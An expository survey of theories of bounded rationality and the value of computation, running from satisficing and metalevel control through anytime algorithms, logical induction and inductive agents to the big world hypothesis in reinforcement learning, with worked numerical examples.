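Whether the saving is worth it depends on the cost of looking. Suppose room quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, each look costs 0.02, and the list is very long. If the best room so far has quality a, one more look improves on it by (1 − a)²/2 on average. This equals the cost when a is 0.8, so the traveller should take the first room of at least that quality. On average she looks at five rooms and gets one worth 0.9, which leaves 0.8 after costs.

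No search rule does better in this example than satisficing with the right aspiration level, but satisficing with the wrong level can do much worse. With a level of 0.99, the traveller would look at a hundred rooms on average, at a total cost of 2, to find a room worth about 1. To find the right level, someone has to know the cost of looking and how room quality varies.

### What a computation is worth

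I. J. Good's standard of rationality, which Russell and Subramanian call metalevel rationality, takes the cost of thinking into account. Schut and Wooldridge explain in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* that Good called it "type II" rationality, to distinguish it from "type I", which ignores that cost. If thinking had no cost, an agent would have no reason to stop. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler describes a principle named after Good, that a rational agent should never turn down free information, because at worst it leaves the agent where it started.

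Russell and Eric Wefald turned type II rationality into a rule for choosing computations in 1991. The net value of a computation is

E[value of the action chosen afterwards] − value of the best action now − cost of the computation.

Suppose the current best action is worth 10, and a computation will show whether another action is worth 12 or 4, which are equally likely. If the result is 12, the agent switches and gains 2. If it is 4, the agent keeps its current choice and gains nothing. The expected gain is 1, so the agent should compute only if the cost is below 1. If the other action could instead be worth 9 or 7, its average value would still be 8, but the computation would be worthless because neither result would change the agent's choice.

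Russell and Wefald's ideal agent keeps performing the computation with the highest net value until no computation has a positive net value, and then acts. To separate the benefit of computing from the loss caused by delay, they assume that a delay lowers the value of every action equally. This is roughly true in chess, where losing a second on the clock matters about the same whichever move the player is considering. The assumption fails for a driver deciding whether to take the next exit, because she may pass it while she thinks.

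### Computations that pay only together

A computation may also be useful because it prepares for another one. Its full value is then an average over everything the agent might go on to compute, which is usually too much to work out. According to Schut and Wooldridge, Russell and Wefald simplify the problem in two ways. Their agent considers only single computations, and it values each one as if it had to act immediately afterwards.

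This can make the agent stop too soon. Suppose the current best action is again worth 10. The rival is worth 14 if two yes-or-no facts have the same answer and 4 if they differ, and each fact takes one computation to settle. After either computation alone, the rival is still worth 9 on average, so the agent keeps its current choice and gains nothing. After both, it switches half the time and gains 4 when it does, for an average gain of 2. If each computation reduces the payoff by 0.5, doing both leaves a net gain of 1, but an agent that looks only one step ahead does neither.

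If its estimates are correct, an agent that ignores the option to continue computing may stop too early but will never continue when it should have stopped, because that option can only add to a computation's value. To avoid stopping too early, the agent would have to compare whole sequences of computations, and deciding what to compute would become a planning problem of its own.

### Algorithms that can stop at any time

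Many algorithms give no answer until they finish, so an agent that stops one halfway has wasted its time. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy studied what they called anytime algorithms. An agent can stop an anytime algorithm at any moment and get an answer, or suspend it and resume it later with little overhead. The answers tend to improve with running time. The algorithm's performance profile gives the expected quality of its answer for each running time, and a designer can estimate this profile from earlier runs.

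One of their examples is a robot courier that has to visit several places. It starts with any route and keeps making small changes that shorten it. Suppose that t seconds of planning save 60 × (1 − e^(−t/10)) seconds of travel on average. At first, each second of planning saves about six seconds of travel. After about 18 seconds, another second of planning saves only one second of travel, so the robot should set off. By then it has saved 50 seconds of travel, or about 32 seconds after subtracting the planning time. If it planned for a minute, it would spend slightly more time than it saved.

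The same reasoning can divide time between several problems. Suppose one decision is due in three seconds and another in five. Successive seconds of thought add 5, 3 and 1 to the value of the earlier decision, and 4, 3, 2 and 1 to that of the later one. Boddy and Dean's method works backwards from the last deadline. The final two seconds come after the earlier decision is due, so they go to the later one, where they add 4 and 3. For the first three seconds, the method picks the largest remaining gains, which are 5 and 3 for the earlier decision and 2 for the later one. The total gain is 17, the most that any division of the time can give.

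Boddy and Dean proved that their method is optimal if the agent knows the deadlines, the values of the decisions are independent, and every profile has diminishing returns. Diminishing returns allow the agent to look only one step ahead without making mistakes. The two yes-or-no facts violate this condition, because the first computation adds nothing and the second adds 2.

### Charging an agent for its program

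Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, include the effort of thinking in the decision problem. The agent chooses a program, and the agent's utility depends on the program's output and complexity. Complexity can mean the program's running time, memory use or size, or how hard the program is to think of.

In their example, the agent has to say whether a number below 2^40 is prime. A correct answer earns 10 and "pass" earns 1, but the agent loses 10 if its program takes more than 2^20 steps. Suppose the agent is sure that a program will answer correctly, but believes it will finish in time only with probability p. The expected payoff from running it is 10 − 10(1 − p) = 10p, so the agent should run it if p is above 0.1 and pass otherwise.

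This calculation requires the agent to be uncertain about mathematical facts. For any particular number, the correct program that needs the least computation simply prints the right answer, and a perfect reasoner would know which program that is. Halpern and colleagues therefore let the agent assign probabilities to mathematically impossible states, such as one in which 91 is prime.

Their model also captures the value of information that helps only with computing. Suppose a secret worth $1,000,000 is in a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits. An agent learns nothing about the secret from the first 20 digits, so standard decision theory assigns them no value. But at one attempt per second, trying every combination would take about 35,000 years without those digits and 12 days with them.

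Charging for computation can also explain behaviour that looks irrational. Halpern and colleagues consider an agent that guesses a hidden bit and pays for each signal it reads. For example, suppose each signal is right 70 percent of the time, a correct guess earns 1, and reading a signal costs 0.02:

| Signals read | Chance of a correct guess | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.680 |
| 2 | 0.700 | 0.660 |
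| 3 | 0.784 | 0.724 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.737 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 0.734 |

An agent that decides in advance how many signals to read should read five and ignore all later ones. To an observer, it would seem to give too much weight to first impressions. The table also includes an example of computations that are worthwhile only together. A second signal can at most tie with the first, so it never improves the guess, and an agent that looks only one step ahead would stop after the first.

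Two such agents with slightly different initial beliefs can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, because one may stop reading after early signals while the other continues. Halpern and colleagues argue that this could be a reasonable response to the cost of processing evidence. They show that such a cost could produce these biases, but not that it does so in people.

### A machine with few states in a changing world

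Halpern and colleagues' other model limits the agent's memory instead of penalizing its use. The agent is a finite automaton, as in Neyman's work on the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it faces a changing environment instead of another player.

The environment is either good or bad, and in the example it switches with a probability of 0.001 per round. A safe action always yields 0, while a risky action yields 1 when the environment is good and -1 when it is bad. The agent does not see these payoffs, but after each risky action it receives one of four signals. Signal 1 has a probability of 0.4 in the good environment and 0.1 in the bad one. These probabilities are reversed for signal 4, and the other two signals are less informative.

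The automaton is a simple counter. It moves up one state after signal 1, moves down one after signal 4, and stays in the same state after any other signal. It takes the safe action only in its lowest state. Since the safe action brings no signals, the automaton occasionally moves up from that state at random to try the risky action again.

In simulations, an automaton with two states earned more than 0.15 per round, and one with five states earned more than 0.4. The maximum is 0.5, because even an agent that always knew the state of the environment could earn 1 only half the time. An agent that always took the same action, or chose at random, would average 0.

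Halpern and colleagues also prove that the average payoff approaches the ceiling as the number of states, N, grows, provided the probability of a change in the environment shrinks fast enough that N times that probability goes to zero. A larger counter is less likely to react to a few misleading signals, but it takes longer to respond to a real change. When the environment turns bad, the count falls by 0.3 per round on average, so a counter at 4 reaches the bottom in about 13 rounds, while one at 100 takes about 333, a third of the average time between changes.

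Halpern and colleagues did not find the best automaton for each N, so the simulations give only a lower bound on what a small memory can achieve. The two models are closely related, since a suitable penalty for each state would lead an agent to choose an automaton with N states.

### A charge for departing from the default

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, use one formula for the cost of any decision. The agent starts with a default policy, Q, which gives the probability of each option before it deliberates. Deliberation changes these probabilities to P. The agent chooses P to maximise

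F(P) = Σ P(x) U(x) − (1/β) × Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where U(x) is the utility of option x and log is the natural logarithm. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q. It is 0 if the agent keeps its default, and grows as P moves away from it. The positive number β, which Ortega and colleagues write as α, sets the price. A high β makes deliberation cheap.

To find the best P, let Z = Σ Q(x) e^(βU(x)) and define

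P*(x) = Q(x) e^(βU(x)) / Z.

Taking logarithms gives U(x) = (1/β) × [ log( P*(x) / Q(x) ) + log Z ]. Substituting this for U(x) in the formula for F gives

F(P) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) × Σ P(x) log( P(x) / P*(x) ).

The remaining sum is the divergence of P from P*. It is never negative, and it is 0 only if P equals P*. The best policy is therefore P*, and its net value is (1/β) log Z. P* multiplies each option's default probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the option's utility.

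For example, with two options of utilities 1 and 0, a uniform default and β = 1, the agent picks the better option with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73. Its expected utility is therefore 0.73, and subtracting the divergence penalty of 0.11 gives a net value of log((e + 1)/2), or about 0.62. Keeping the default would give a net value of 0.5. Always picking the better option would give an expected utility of 1 but a penalty of log 2, or about 0.69, for a net value of 0.31. The agent therefore does best by choosing partly at random, which an agent that maximised expected utility alone would never need to do.

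| β | Chance of choosing the better option | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 20 | almost 1 | 0.97 |

An agent can follow this rule without computing Z. It draws an option from the default, accepts it with probability e^(β(U(x) − U*)), where U* is the highest available utility, and draws again if it rejects the option. Ortega and colleagues describe this as a form of satisficing. In one simulation they used a million policies whose utilities were the squares of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. With β = 10, their formulas imply that the agent examines about 19 policies on average before it stops, and that the policies it accepts have an average utility of 0.89. With a billion policies and the same spread of utilities, it would still examine about 19.

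### Whether the charge measures computing

Ortega and colleagues derive the penalty for thinking from random search. If a fraction p of the options are acceptable, the agent needs 1/p draws on average to find one. They require the penalties for successive stages of a search to add up, so narrowing a million options to a thousand and then the thousand to one carries the same total penalty as narrowing the million to one in a single stage. The penalty must then be proportional to the logarithm of the number of draws.

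But the charge is a very misleading estimate of electricity costs, because computing time and energy grow with the number of draws, not with its logarithm. Finding one option in a thousand takes a thousand draws, and the charge is 6.9/β. Finding one option in a million takes a thousand times as many draws, but the charge only doubles.

In this sampling method, the divergence does not even equal the logarithm of the average number of draws. In the example with two options and β = 1, the agent needs 1.46 draws on average. The logarithm of 1.46 is 0.38, but the divergence is only 0.11. The other 0.27 comes from the difficulty of accepting the worse option, which Ortega and colleagues count as part of that option's lower utility.

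The penalty also doesn't depend on how hard an option is to evaluate. If the agent starts from a uniform default over "prime" and "not prime", the penalty for settling on either answer is log 2 divided by β, whether the number has two digits or two thousand. Ortega and colleagues assume in their basic algorithm that evaluating an option takes a constant number of steps. In Halpern and colleagues' model, the penalty can depend on the actual running time, but the agent then needs a separate estimate of that time for each program.

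The divergence is therefore better understood as a measure of how far deliberation has moved the agent from its default. It can also measure the amount of computation when the agent searches at random and each option is equally easy to evaluate, but only on a logarithmic scale. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree on how to interpret the quantities in the theory.

### Learning when to decide

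An agent can also use experience to learn when thinking is worthwhile. In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on Atari video games. They started with DQN, a standard program that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. The games run at 60 frames per second, and DQN makes a decision every five frames, or 12 times a second.

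Orenstein and colleagues' version, Compute DQN, chooses an action and whether to repeat it for 5, 10, 20 or 40 frames, then does almost no computing until the next decision. Each decision lowers its reward by a fixed amount, equal to the average reward per decision of a fully trained DQN. An agent that played exactly like the trained DQN would therefore have a net reward of zero, so the penalty strongly favors deciding less often.

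Both programs trained for 40 million decisions on each game, with ten runs per game. Across 46 games, Compute DQN made 3.6 decisions per second on average and scored higher than DQN on 75 percent of the games. Its largest gain was 487 percent, on *Amidar*, and its largest loss was 30 percent, on *Demon Attack*. These scores do not include the charge for decisions.

The program also learned when to make decisions more often. In *Pong*, it tended to make more decisions just before the ball reached its paddle and fewer after hitting the ball. In *Breakout*, it made decisions more often as the ball sped up and less often when the ball was trapped behind the wall of blocks.

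Orenstein and colleagues also varied the charge from one tenth to ten times its usual size, in shorter runs on three games. The agents made fewer decisions as the charge rose. Their scores also fell in *Breakout* and *Asterix*, but in *Pong* they could play well with very few decisions.

The higher scores are harder to interpret than the lower decision rate, because both programs made the same number of decisions during training and Compute DQN therefore saw roughly three times as much of each game. Orenstein and colleagues respond that the games with the greatest savings were not generally those with the greatest improvements. They suggest that repeating actions may also help an agent explore, or learn which of its actions led to a reward.

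The savings are counted in decisions rather than in measured energy or time. Compute DQN controls only how often it runs its whole network, so it can't use more computation on a harder decision. It doesn't need to calculate the value of a computation, because the penalty for computing is part of the reward and it learns the value of a long or short pause as it does for any other action.

Agents built on language models have more ways to use computation. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes an agent that monitors a cloud computing service. When the agent notices a problem, it may start new machines and run paid diagnostic tools, and its owner may discover the cost only after it has exceeded the budget. An operating system can stop a program that exceeds a fixed limit, but only after the money has been spent.

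Foster wants such agents to reason about budgets instead. A budget could cover money, time, risk or tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. The agent would predict how much of its budget a step will use before taking it, devote more to valuable goals, and simplify its approach as the budget runs low. Foster's paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments. To apply Russell and Wefald's rule, such an agent would also need to know how much another thousand tokens of reasoning would likely improve its answer. A performance profile contains this kind of information.

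### Deciding how long to decide

Horvitz noted that an agent that reasons about how to choose could do so forever. Thorstad considers someone deciding how much to save for retirement. She can pick an amount at once or choose a method for calculating it. Choosing a method takes effort too, so she may need a way to choose among methods, then a way to choose that, and so on. Ortega and colleagues make the same objection to any agent that maximises utility minus the cost of deliberation, because the maximisation itself has a cost that the agent has not yet subtracted.

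In practice, there is often little to gain beyond the first few levels. Suppose an agent meets two kinds of problem equally often. Thinking costs 0.5 in both, but it gains 1 in one kind and nothing in the other. Always thinking and never thinking both have an average net value of 0. A quick check that identifies the kind of problem would raise the average to 0.25, minus the cost of the check. If the check costs 0.05, the agent averages 0.20. Deciding whether to run the check can add at most another 0.05, because no procedure can average more than 0.25.

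This gives the agent a reason to stop, but it doesn't prove that every hierarchy of decisions has a rational stopping point. Thorstad reviews two attempts to prove this. Barton Lipman's 1991 model extends the hierarchy, usually through uncountably many levels, until it reaches a problem that already includes every further level. Philippe Mongin tries to show that, from some level upwards, rational deliberation always leads to the same action. Thorstad doubts that either describes a bounded agent's situation, since such an agent could not represent a hierarchy of this kind.

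Ortega and colleagues instead remove the cost from the agent's reasoning. Their agent tries to maximise utility alone and produces a series of provisional answers until something interrupts it. To an observer, the final answer looks like the best balance between utility and cost, but the agent never has to calculate that balance. This works for an agent with an unpredictable deadline, but not for the robot courier, which has to decide for itself when to stop planning and set off.

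Someone other than the agent can also do the evaluation, as the designer does under Russell and Subramanian's best-program standard. Icard (2023) likewise points out in *Resource Rationality* that the probabilities and utilities used to judge an agent need not be the agent's own. The agent can then follow a stopping rule without knowing why it works, although the designer still has to find a good one.

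Thorstad warns that a good rule can produce a bad choice. Simon called behaviour procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. By that standard, the traveller acts rationally even if her sensible search ends with a poor room at $149. Thorstad prefers to judge actions separately from the methods that lead to them. On this view, it can be rational for the traveller to satisfice even though she had more reason to book another room.

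## The view that a bounded agent need only match every efficient rival over time

An agent that decides whether a computation is worth running has to guess what it will find before running it. Halpern and colleagues' agent needed a probability that its primality test would finish in time, but their model gives no way to arrive at a reasonable one. A theory of belief from 2016 and a theory of choice from 2023 address this problem with a standard that a program can provably meet. The agent must ensure that no efficient rival can keep outdoing it forever, but it need not be right or run the best program for its machine. If no efficient program can make progress on a problem, the agent need not either.

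### A bet on a digit of pi

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent choosing between two options. One gives a reward equal to the 10^100-th binary digit of pi, and the other gives a guaranteed reward of 0.6. Under standard decision theory, the agent should work out the digit and take the first option if it is 1. That calculation is probably infeasible, so a real agent cannot use this advice. Most people would take the 0.6, since a digit they cannot predict is worth 0.5 on average.

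Standard probability theory cannot justify that choice because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, show how this assumption follows from the laws of probability. Under one law, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is a 7. If B is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, because any statement implies a true one, so the agent must be as sure of B as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If B is false, the same law requires the agent to be certain that B is false. The agent therefore cannot give B a probability of 10 percent, as a sensible person would before calculating the digit.

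An agent has to look at a coin to learn how it landed, but it can work out an unknown digit of pi just by thinking. A theory of bounded belief needs a rule for what probabilities the agent should assign to the possible digits until then.

### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. Every sentence in a formal language, such as that of arithmetic, has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts a price for every share and must buy or sell at that price. A price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 75 percent. Meanwhile a slow process, such as a program that searches for proofs, adds to a list of proven theorems.

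A trader is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell, given the prices so far. It is efficient if its running time on day n is at most polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings on a given day under every assignment of true or false to sentences that is consistent with propositional logic and the theorems on the list. A trader exploits the market if, over all days, these values have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

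Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 10. Before then, the trader can lose at most $4.50. From then on, every share is worth $1, so the trader's profit is $5 on day 10 and $500 on day 1,000. The trader exploits the market, and the reasoner can prevent this only by raising the price.

A trader can profit without knowing which claims are true. Suppose each share pays $1 if its claim is true, and a trader buys ten shares of one claim at 20 cents and ten of another at 30 cents, for $5 in all. If a proof then shows that at least one of the two claims is true, the shares are worth at least $10, even if nobody ever finds out which one.

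The criterion weakens an older one from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who argued that a rational person's probabilities should not let a bookmaker offer them a set of bets that is certain to lose money. A bookmaker who knows a theorem that the person has not yet proved can always offer such bets, so only a logically omniscient person is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues' criterion protects the reasoner only against bookmakers whose strategies run in polynomial time.

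### How to build the market

The algorithm in *Logical Induction* has three parts:

- The first part limits each trader's losses. Given a trader and a budget of b dollars, it scales down any trade that could cost the trader more than b in total.
- The second part combines all the efficient traders into one. It works through a list of them, adding one a day, and gives trader number k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too.
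- The third part sets the prices. On day n it looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Those gains add up to less than $1 over all time, so the combined trader cannot exploit the market, and neither can anyone else.

Suitable prices exist because each trader's orders must change continuously with the prices. Without this rule, a trader could buy the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other. No price would then be suitable, because the trader would buy the sentence whenever it was true and sell it whenever it was false. A trader whose orders change continuously, and who buys at one price and sells at another, must do neither at some price in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to many sentences at once, and the algorithm finds the prices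 by trying one list of fractions after another.

The proof limits every trader's gains, but the limit can be enormous. The weights imply that trader number k with budget b can gain at most about 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For trader number 100 with a budget of $1, the limit is about 10^31 dollars.

### What a logical inductor learns

The criterion implies many properties, including that the price of each sentence must eventually settle. If a price kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60, a trader who never held more than one share could buy low, sell high, and earn at least 20 cents on every swing. The settled prices obey the laws of probability, and they are $1 for every theorem and $0 for every sentence that the axioms refute.

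A program that waited for proofs would also get the theorems right eventually, but an inductor can get them right long before they are proved. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. The statement that it does so on input n is easy to write down, but the only way to prove it may be to run the program for a very long time. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the inductor's price for the nth statement on day n approaches $1, however long the proofs take. They compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough earlier ones.

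If no efficient method predicts the digits of pi, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. An inductor's beliefs about its own current prices also become accurate, and it comes to treat its future prices as more reliable than its present ones.

All these results concern the limit, and no program can calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could calculate, for any theorem and any margin, such as one cent, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. Another program could then test whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while watching for a price that is still too low after the calculated day. One or the other must turn up, because the price of a sentence that is not a theorem settles below $1. But no program can decide which sentences of arithmetic are theorems.

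Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's running time "underspecified", because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions, and elsewhere they call it "abysmal". To check one set of prices, the third part has to consider every combination of truth values for the sentences that the combined trader trades. 100 unrelated sentences have about 10^30 combinations.

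### From beliefs to choices

A logical inductor sets prices but makes no decisions, not even about what to think about next. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, an agent cannot simply use an inductor's prices to choose the action with the highest expected utility, because it would need reliable prices for the outcomes of actions it does not take.

The difficulty is greatest when the environment can predict the agent. In one example, the first option pays 0.5, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this same problem and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know its choice in advance. If it were going to choose the first option, the second would pay 1 and be better, and if it were going to choose the second, that option would pay 0 and the first would be better. Therefore, no deterministic agent can know the values of both options and choose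 the better one.

Oesterheld and colleagues therefore judge an agent only by rewards it actually receives. The agent faces a sequence of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1, and each time it makes a choice and estimates the reward. It also considers a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend a choice and promise a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

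- It does not overestimate. In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- It rejects a hypothesis only with good reason. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must test it by following its recommendations. On those tests, the total reward minus the total promised must fall without limit.

In the example with the prediction, one hypothesis recommends the first option and promises a reward of 0.5. The reward is always at least that high, so the agent may reject the hypothesis only finitely often. The agent's estimates must therefore be at least 0.5 from some point on, and its long-run average reward must also be at least 0.5. Since the second option yields 0 whenever the agent takes it, the agent has to choose the first option almost always.

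### An auction among hypotheses

An agent can meet both conditions by holding an auction before each decision. Every hypothesis has an account that starts at 0 and receives a small allowance each round. It bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.

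Suppose that in round t the agent can choose either a guaranteed reward of 0.6 or a reward equal to the binary digit of pi at position 2^t after the point. A bold hypothesis recommends the digit and promises a reward of 1, while a cautious one recommends the guaranteed option and promises 0.6. Each hypothesis gets an allowance of 1/t in round t, and the bold one wins the tie in the first round.

| Round | Bold bid | Cautious bid | Agent's choice | Reward | Bold balance afterwards |
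|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | digit | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.60 | digit | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | sure option | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.60 | digit | 1 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.60 | digit | 0 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.60 | sure option | 0.6 | 0.62 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.60 | digit | 0 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.60 | sure option | 0.6 | 0.27 |

The bold hypothesis does not win again until round 13. After the first round, it has to pay more than 0.6 to win a reward that averages 0.5, so it loses at least 0.1 per test on average. Its allowances total only about 14.4 over a million rounds. If the digits behave like coin tosses, the agent will therefore follow it at most about 150 times in those rounds and take the sure option in the rest.

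If the sure option gave a reward of only 0.4, a hypothesis that recommended betting on the digit and predicted a reward of 0.49 would gain wealth with each test, and the agent would learn to bet on the digit. The agent's total overestimate can never exceed the total allowances. With two hypotheses, the overestimate therefore averages less than 0.00003 per round after a million rounds.

AIXItl uses formal proofs to keep programs from overestimating their future reward. The auction relies on each program's track record instead, so it can use a good hypothesis that nobody can prove to be good.

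Oesterheld and colleagues also show that if each hypothesis takes on the order of g(t) steps in round t, the agent needs g(t) × q(t) steps, where q must grow without limit but can grow as slowly as the designer likes. The agent therefore has to be slightly slower than the rivals it must match. If it needed only g(t) steps, a hypothesis could run the agent's own program, recommend a different option from the one the agent chooses, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would then reject this hypothesis every time without ever testing it.

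### Guarantees for every environment

Vanessa Kosoy wants similar guarantees for agents whose actions have lasting effects. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023* (Kosoy, 2023) sets out a programme for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents as a basis for making AI safe. She starts from AIXI and lists its flaws. Limiting the running time of its hypotheses usually gives an agent that is computable but still infeasible. AIXI is also optimal only on average over environments, so it may do badly in the one it is in.

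Kosoy would prefer a guarantee that holds in every environment the agent considers. The usual form is a bound on regret, which is the reward that the best policy for the environment would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average regret per step goes to zero. Agents can achieve this in polynomial time for some classes of environment, such as MDPs with few states, but Kosoy considers all the known classes seriously inadequate.

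An environment with a short description can still take a long time to learn. In one of her examples, an agent enters bits at a terminal and earns nothing until it has entered the right password. If the password is 30 bits long, 30 bits are enough to specify it, and an agent that knows which bits to enter can reach any state within about 30 steps. But an agent that doesn't know the password needs about half a billion attempts on average to find it.

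An agent with limited computing power can also only use hypotheses it can compute with, and none of these is likely to describe the real world exactly. Kosoy's approach, infra-Bayesianism, allows hypotheses that describe only part of the environment. The agent chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result, as if an opponent controlled everything the hypothesis leaves open.

Work on this approach continues. In one model in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), a hypothesis sets only a lower limit on an expected quantity that includes the reward, much like a promise in the auction. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports a simulation in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two gambles. Each gamble's odds may change at every step, and the agent knows only their range. For example, if one gamble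 wins between 10 and 70 percent of the time and the other between 40 and 60 percent, the cautious choice is the second. The infra-Bayesian agent's worst-case regret was lower than a classical agent's. The paper cautions that this does not demonstrate meaningful learning by either agent.

Oesterheld and colleagues object to regret as a standard when the environment predicts the agent's choices. Suppose an agent chooses the first of two options with probability p. The first pays 0.25 + 0.5p, and the second pays 0.25p more than the first. An agent that always takes the first earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because the second would have paid 1. An agent that always takes the second has no regret but earns only 0.25. The objection applies when regret compares single actions. Kosoy's measure compares whole policies, so it would favour always taking the first option.

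### Mistakes that cannot be undone

An agent that learns by trial and error may make a mistake from which it cannot recover. Kosoy gives an example with two possible environments. In one, action A leads to a reward of −1 at every later step and action B to a reward of +1. In the other, the rewards are reversed. The agent has to choose before it has any evidence about which environment it is in. However it chooses, even at random, its expected reward in one of the two environments is at least 1 per step below the best possible, so no agent can have a useful regret bound for a class that contains both.

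The theory of Oesterheld and colleagues has a worse problem. Suppose that in each round an agent can take a safe reward of 0.6 or pull a lever that gives no reward and reduces all later rewards to 0. One very simple hypothesis recommends the lever and promises a reward of 1. As long as the agent leaves the lever alone, it gets 0.6 a round, so its estimates cannot stay at 1 without being too high on average. The hypothesis therefore promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, and the criterion requires any agent that considers the hypothesis to test it eventually by pulling the lever. Afterwards the agent can still meet the criterion while getting nothing, because no hypothesis can then lead to a reward above 0.

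Oesterheld and colleagues say they want the agent to choose the option with the highest reward in the present decision, regardless of the effect on later ones. Their theory therefore does not cover the lever, but it also does not cover most planning problems. Such an agent would never pay 1 to repair a broken machine it owned, since the earnings come only at later steps. A designer could treat a long plan as a single decision, but the agent would then learn from only one reward per plan.

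Logical inductors avoid the problem of traps as long as they only set prices, because a bad price does not stop new theorems from arriving. Kosoy attributes the problem to the usual definition of a guarantee, not to the agent, and acknowledges that a better definition is hard to find.

### How long the agent may have to wait

Like limit computability, a guarantee about the long-run average places no limit on what happens in any finite period. For the auction, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest one natural choice of allowance, 1/(t × i²) for hypothesis number i in round t. The tenth hypothesis would then need more than 10^25 rounds to accumulate the 0.6 it needs to outbid the cautious one.

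The proof also permits allowances that shrink more slowly. With 1/(√t × i²), the tenth hypothesis would be ready in fewer than 1,000 rounds, although the agent would also spend more rounds testing bad hypotheses. But a program of 100 bits may be about the 10^30th on the list, and it would still not be ready for about 10^119 rounds. AIXItl runs every program on its list before each decision, whereas the auction admits them gradually. Admitting them gradually reduces the computation needed for each decision but can delay the benefit from a good program beyond any realistic lifetime.

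*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) criticises logical induction on similar grounds. It points out that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task requires, so an engineer cannot use the theory to predict how a particular system will perform.

Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use". They compare their algorithm to Solomonoff's uncomputable method of prediction, whose basic idea of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is now common in machine learning. They hope that logical induction will lead to useful methods in the same way. Replacing the polynomial-time traders with faster ones, such as linear-time traders, also gives a quicker inductor with weaker guarantees. Ten years later, *Math for AI safety*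 (2026) still presents logical induction as a mathematically precise answer to the problem of uncertainty about unproved statements. It suggests that an agent could use a logical inductor to estimate whether another program will cooperate while still looking for a proof.

Oesterheld and colleagues argue that nobody can do much better than match every efficient rival over time, because no theory could tell an agent how to make the best use of ten hours on a particular computer for any problem it might face. They contrast their agent with Russell and Subramanian's bounded-optimal agent, which is the best possible for its machine from the first decision but is generally hard to design. Their own construction works for any list of hypotheses that a program can generate, but it ensures reasonable behaviour only in the limit. They leave open whether it can help anyone build a better system.

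## The view that an agent smaller than its world should never stop learning

A logical inductor's prices eventually settle, and most learning algorithms are also designed to converge, meaning to approach one solution and stay there. Some researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, think this is the wrong goal for a small agent in a large world. Any single policy that fits in the agent's memory will perform poorly in many situations, so they want the agent to keep replacing what it knows with whatever is most useful now.

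### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set out this idea in *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The hypothesis is that in many decision problems, the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. The agent therefore cannot store the right action for every state, even with unlimited data. The owner of three hundred machines, for example, cannot store a full table of actions.

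Suppose her machines are spread across ten halls, thirty to a hall, and she works in one hall for a month at a time. Every machine has its own breakdown rate, but she can remember only thirty numbers. She would do better to learn the rates of the thirty machines around her, and replace them when she moves to the next hall, than to remember one average rate for each group of ten machines. The averages would fit in her memory but would be slightly wrong everywhere. She therefore has to keep learning as she moves between halls, even though the machines' breakdown rates never change.

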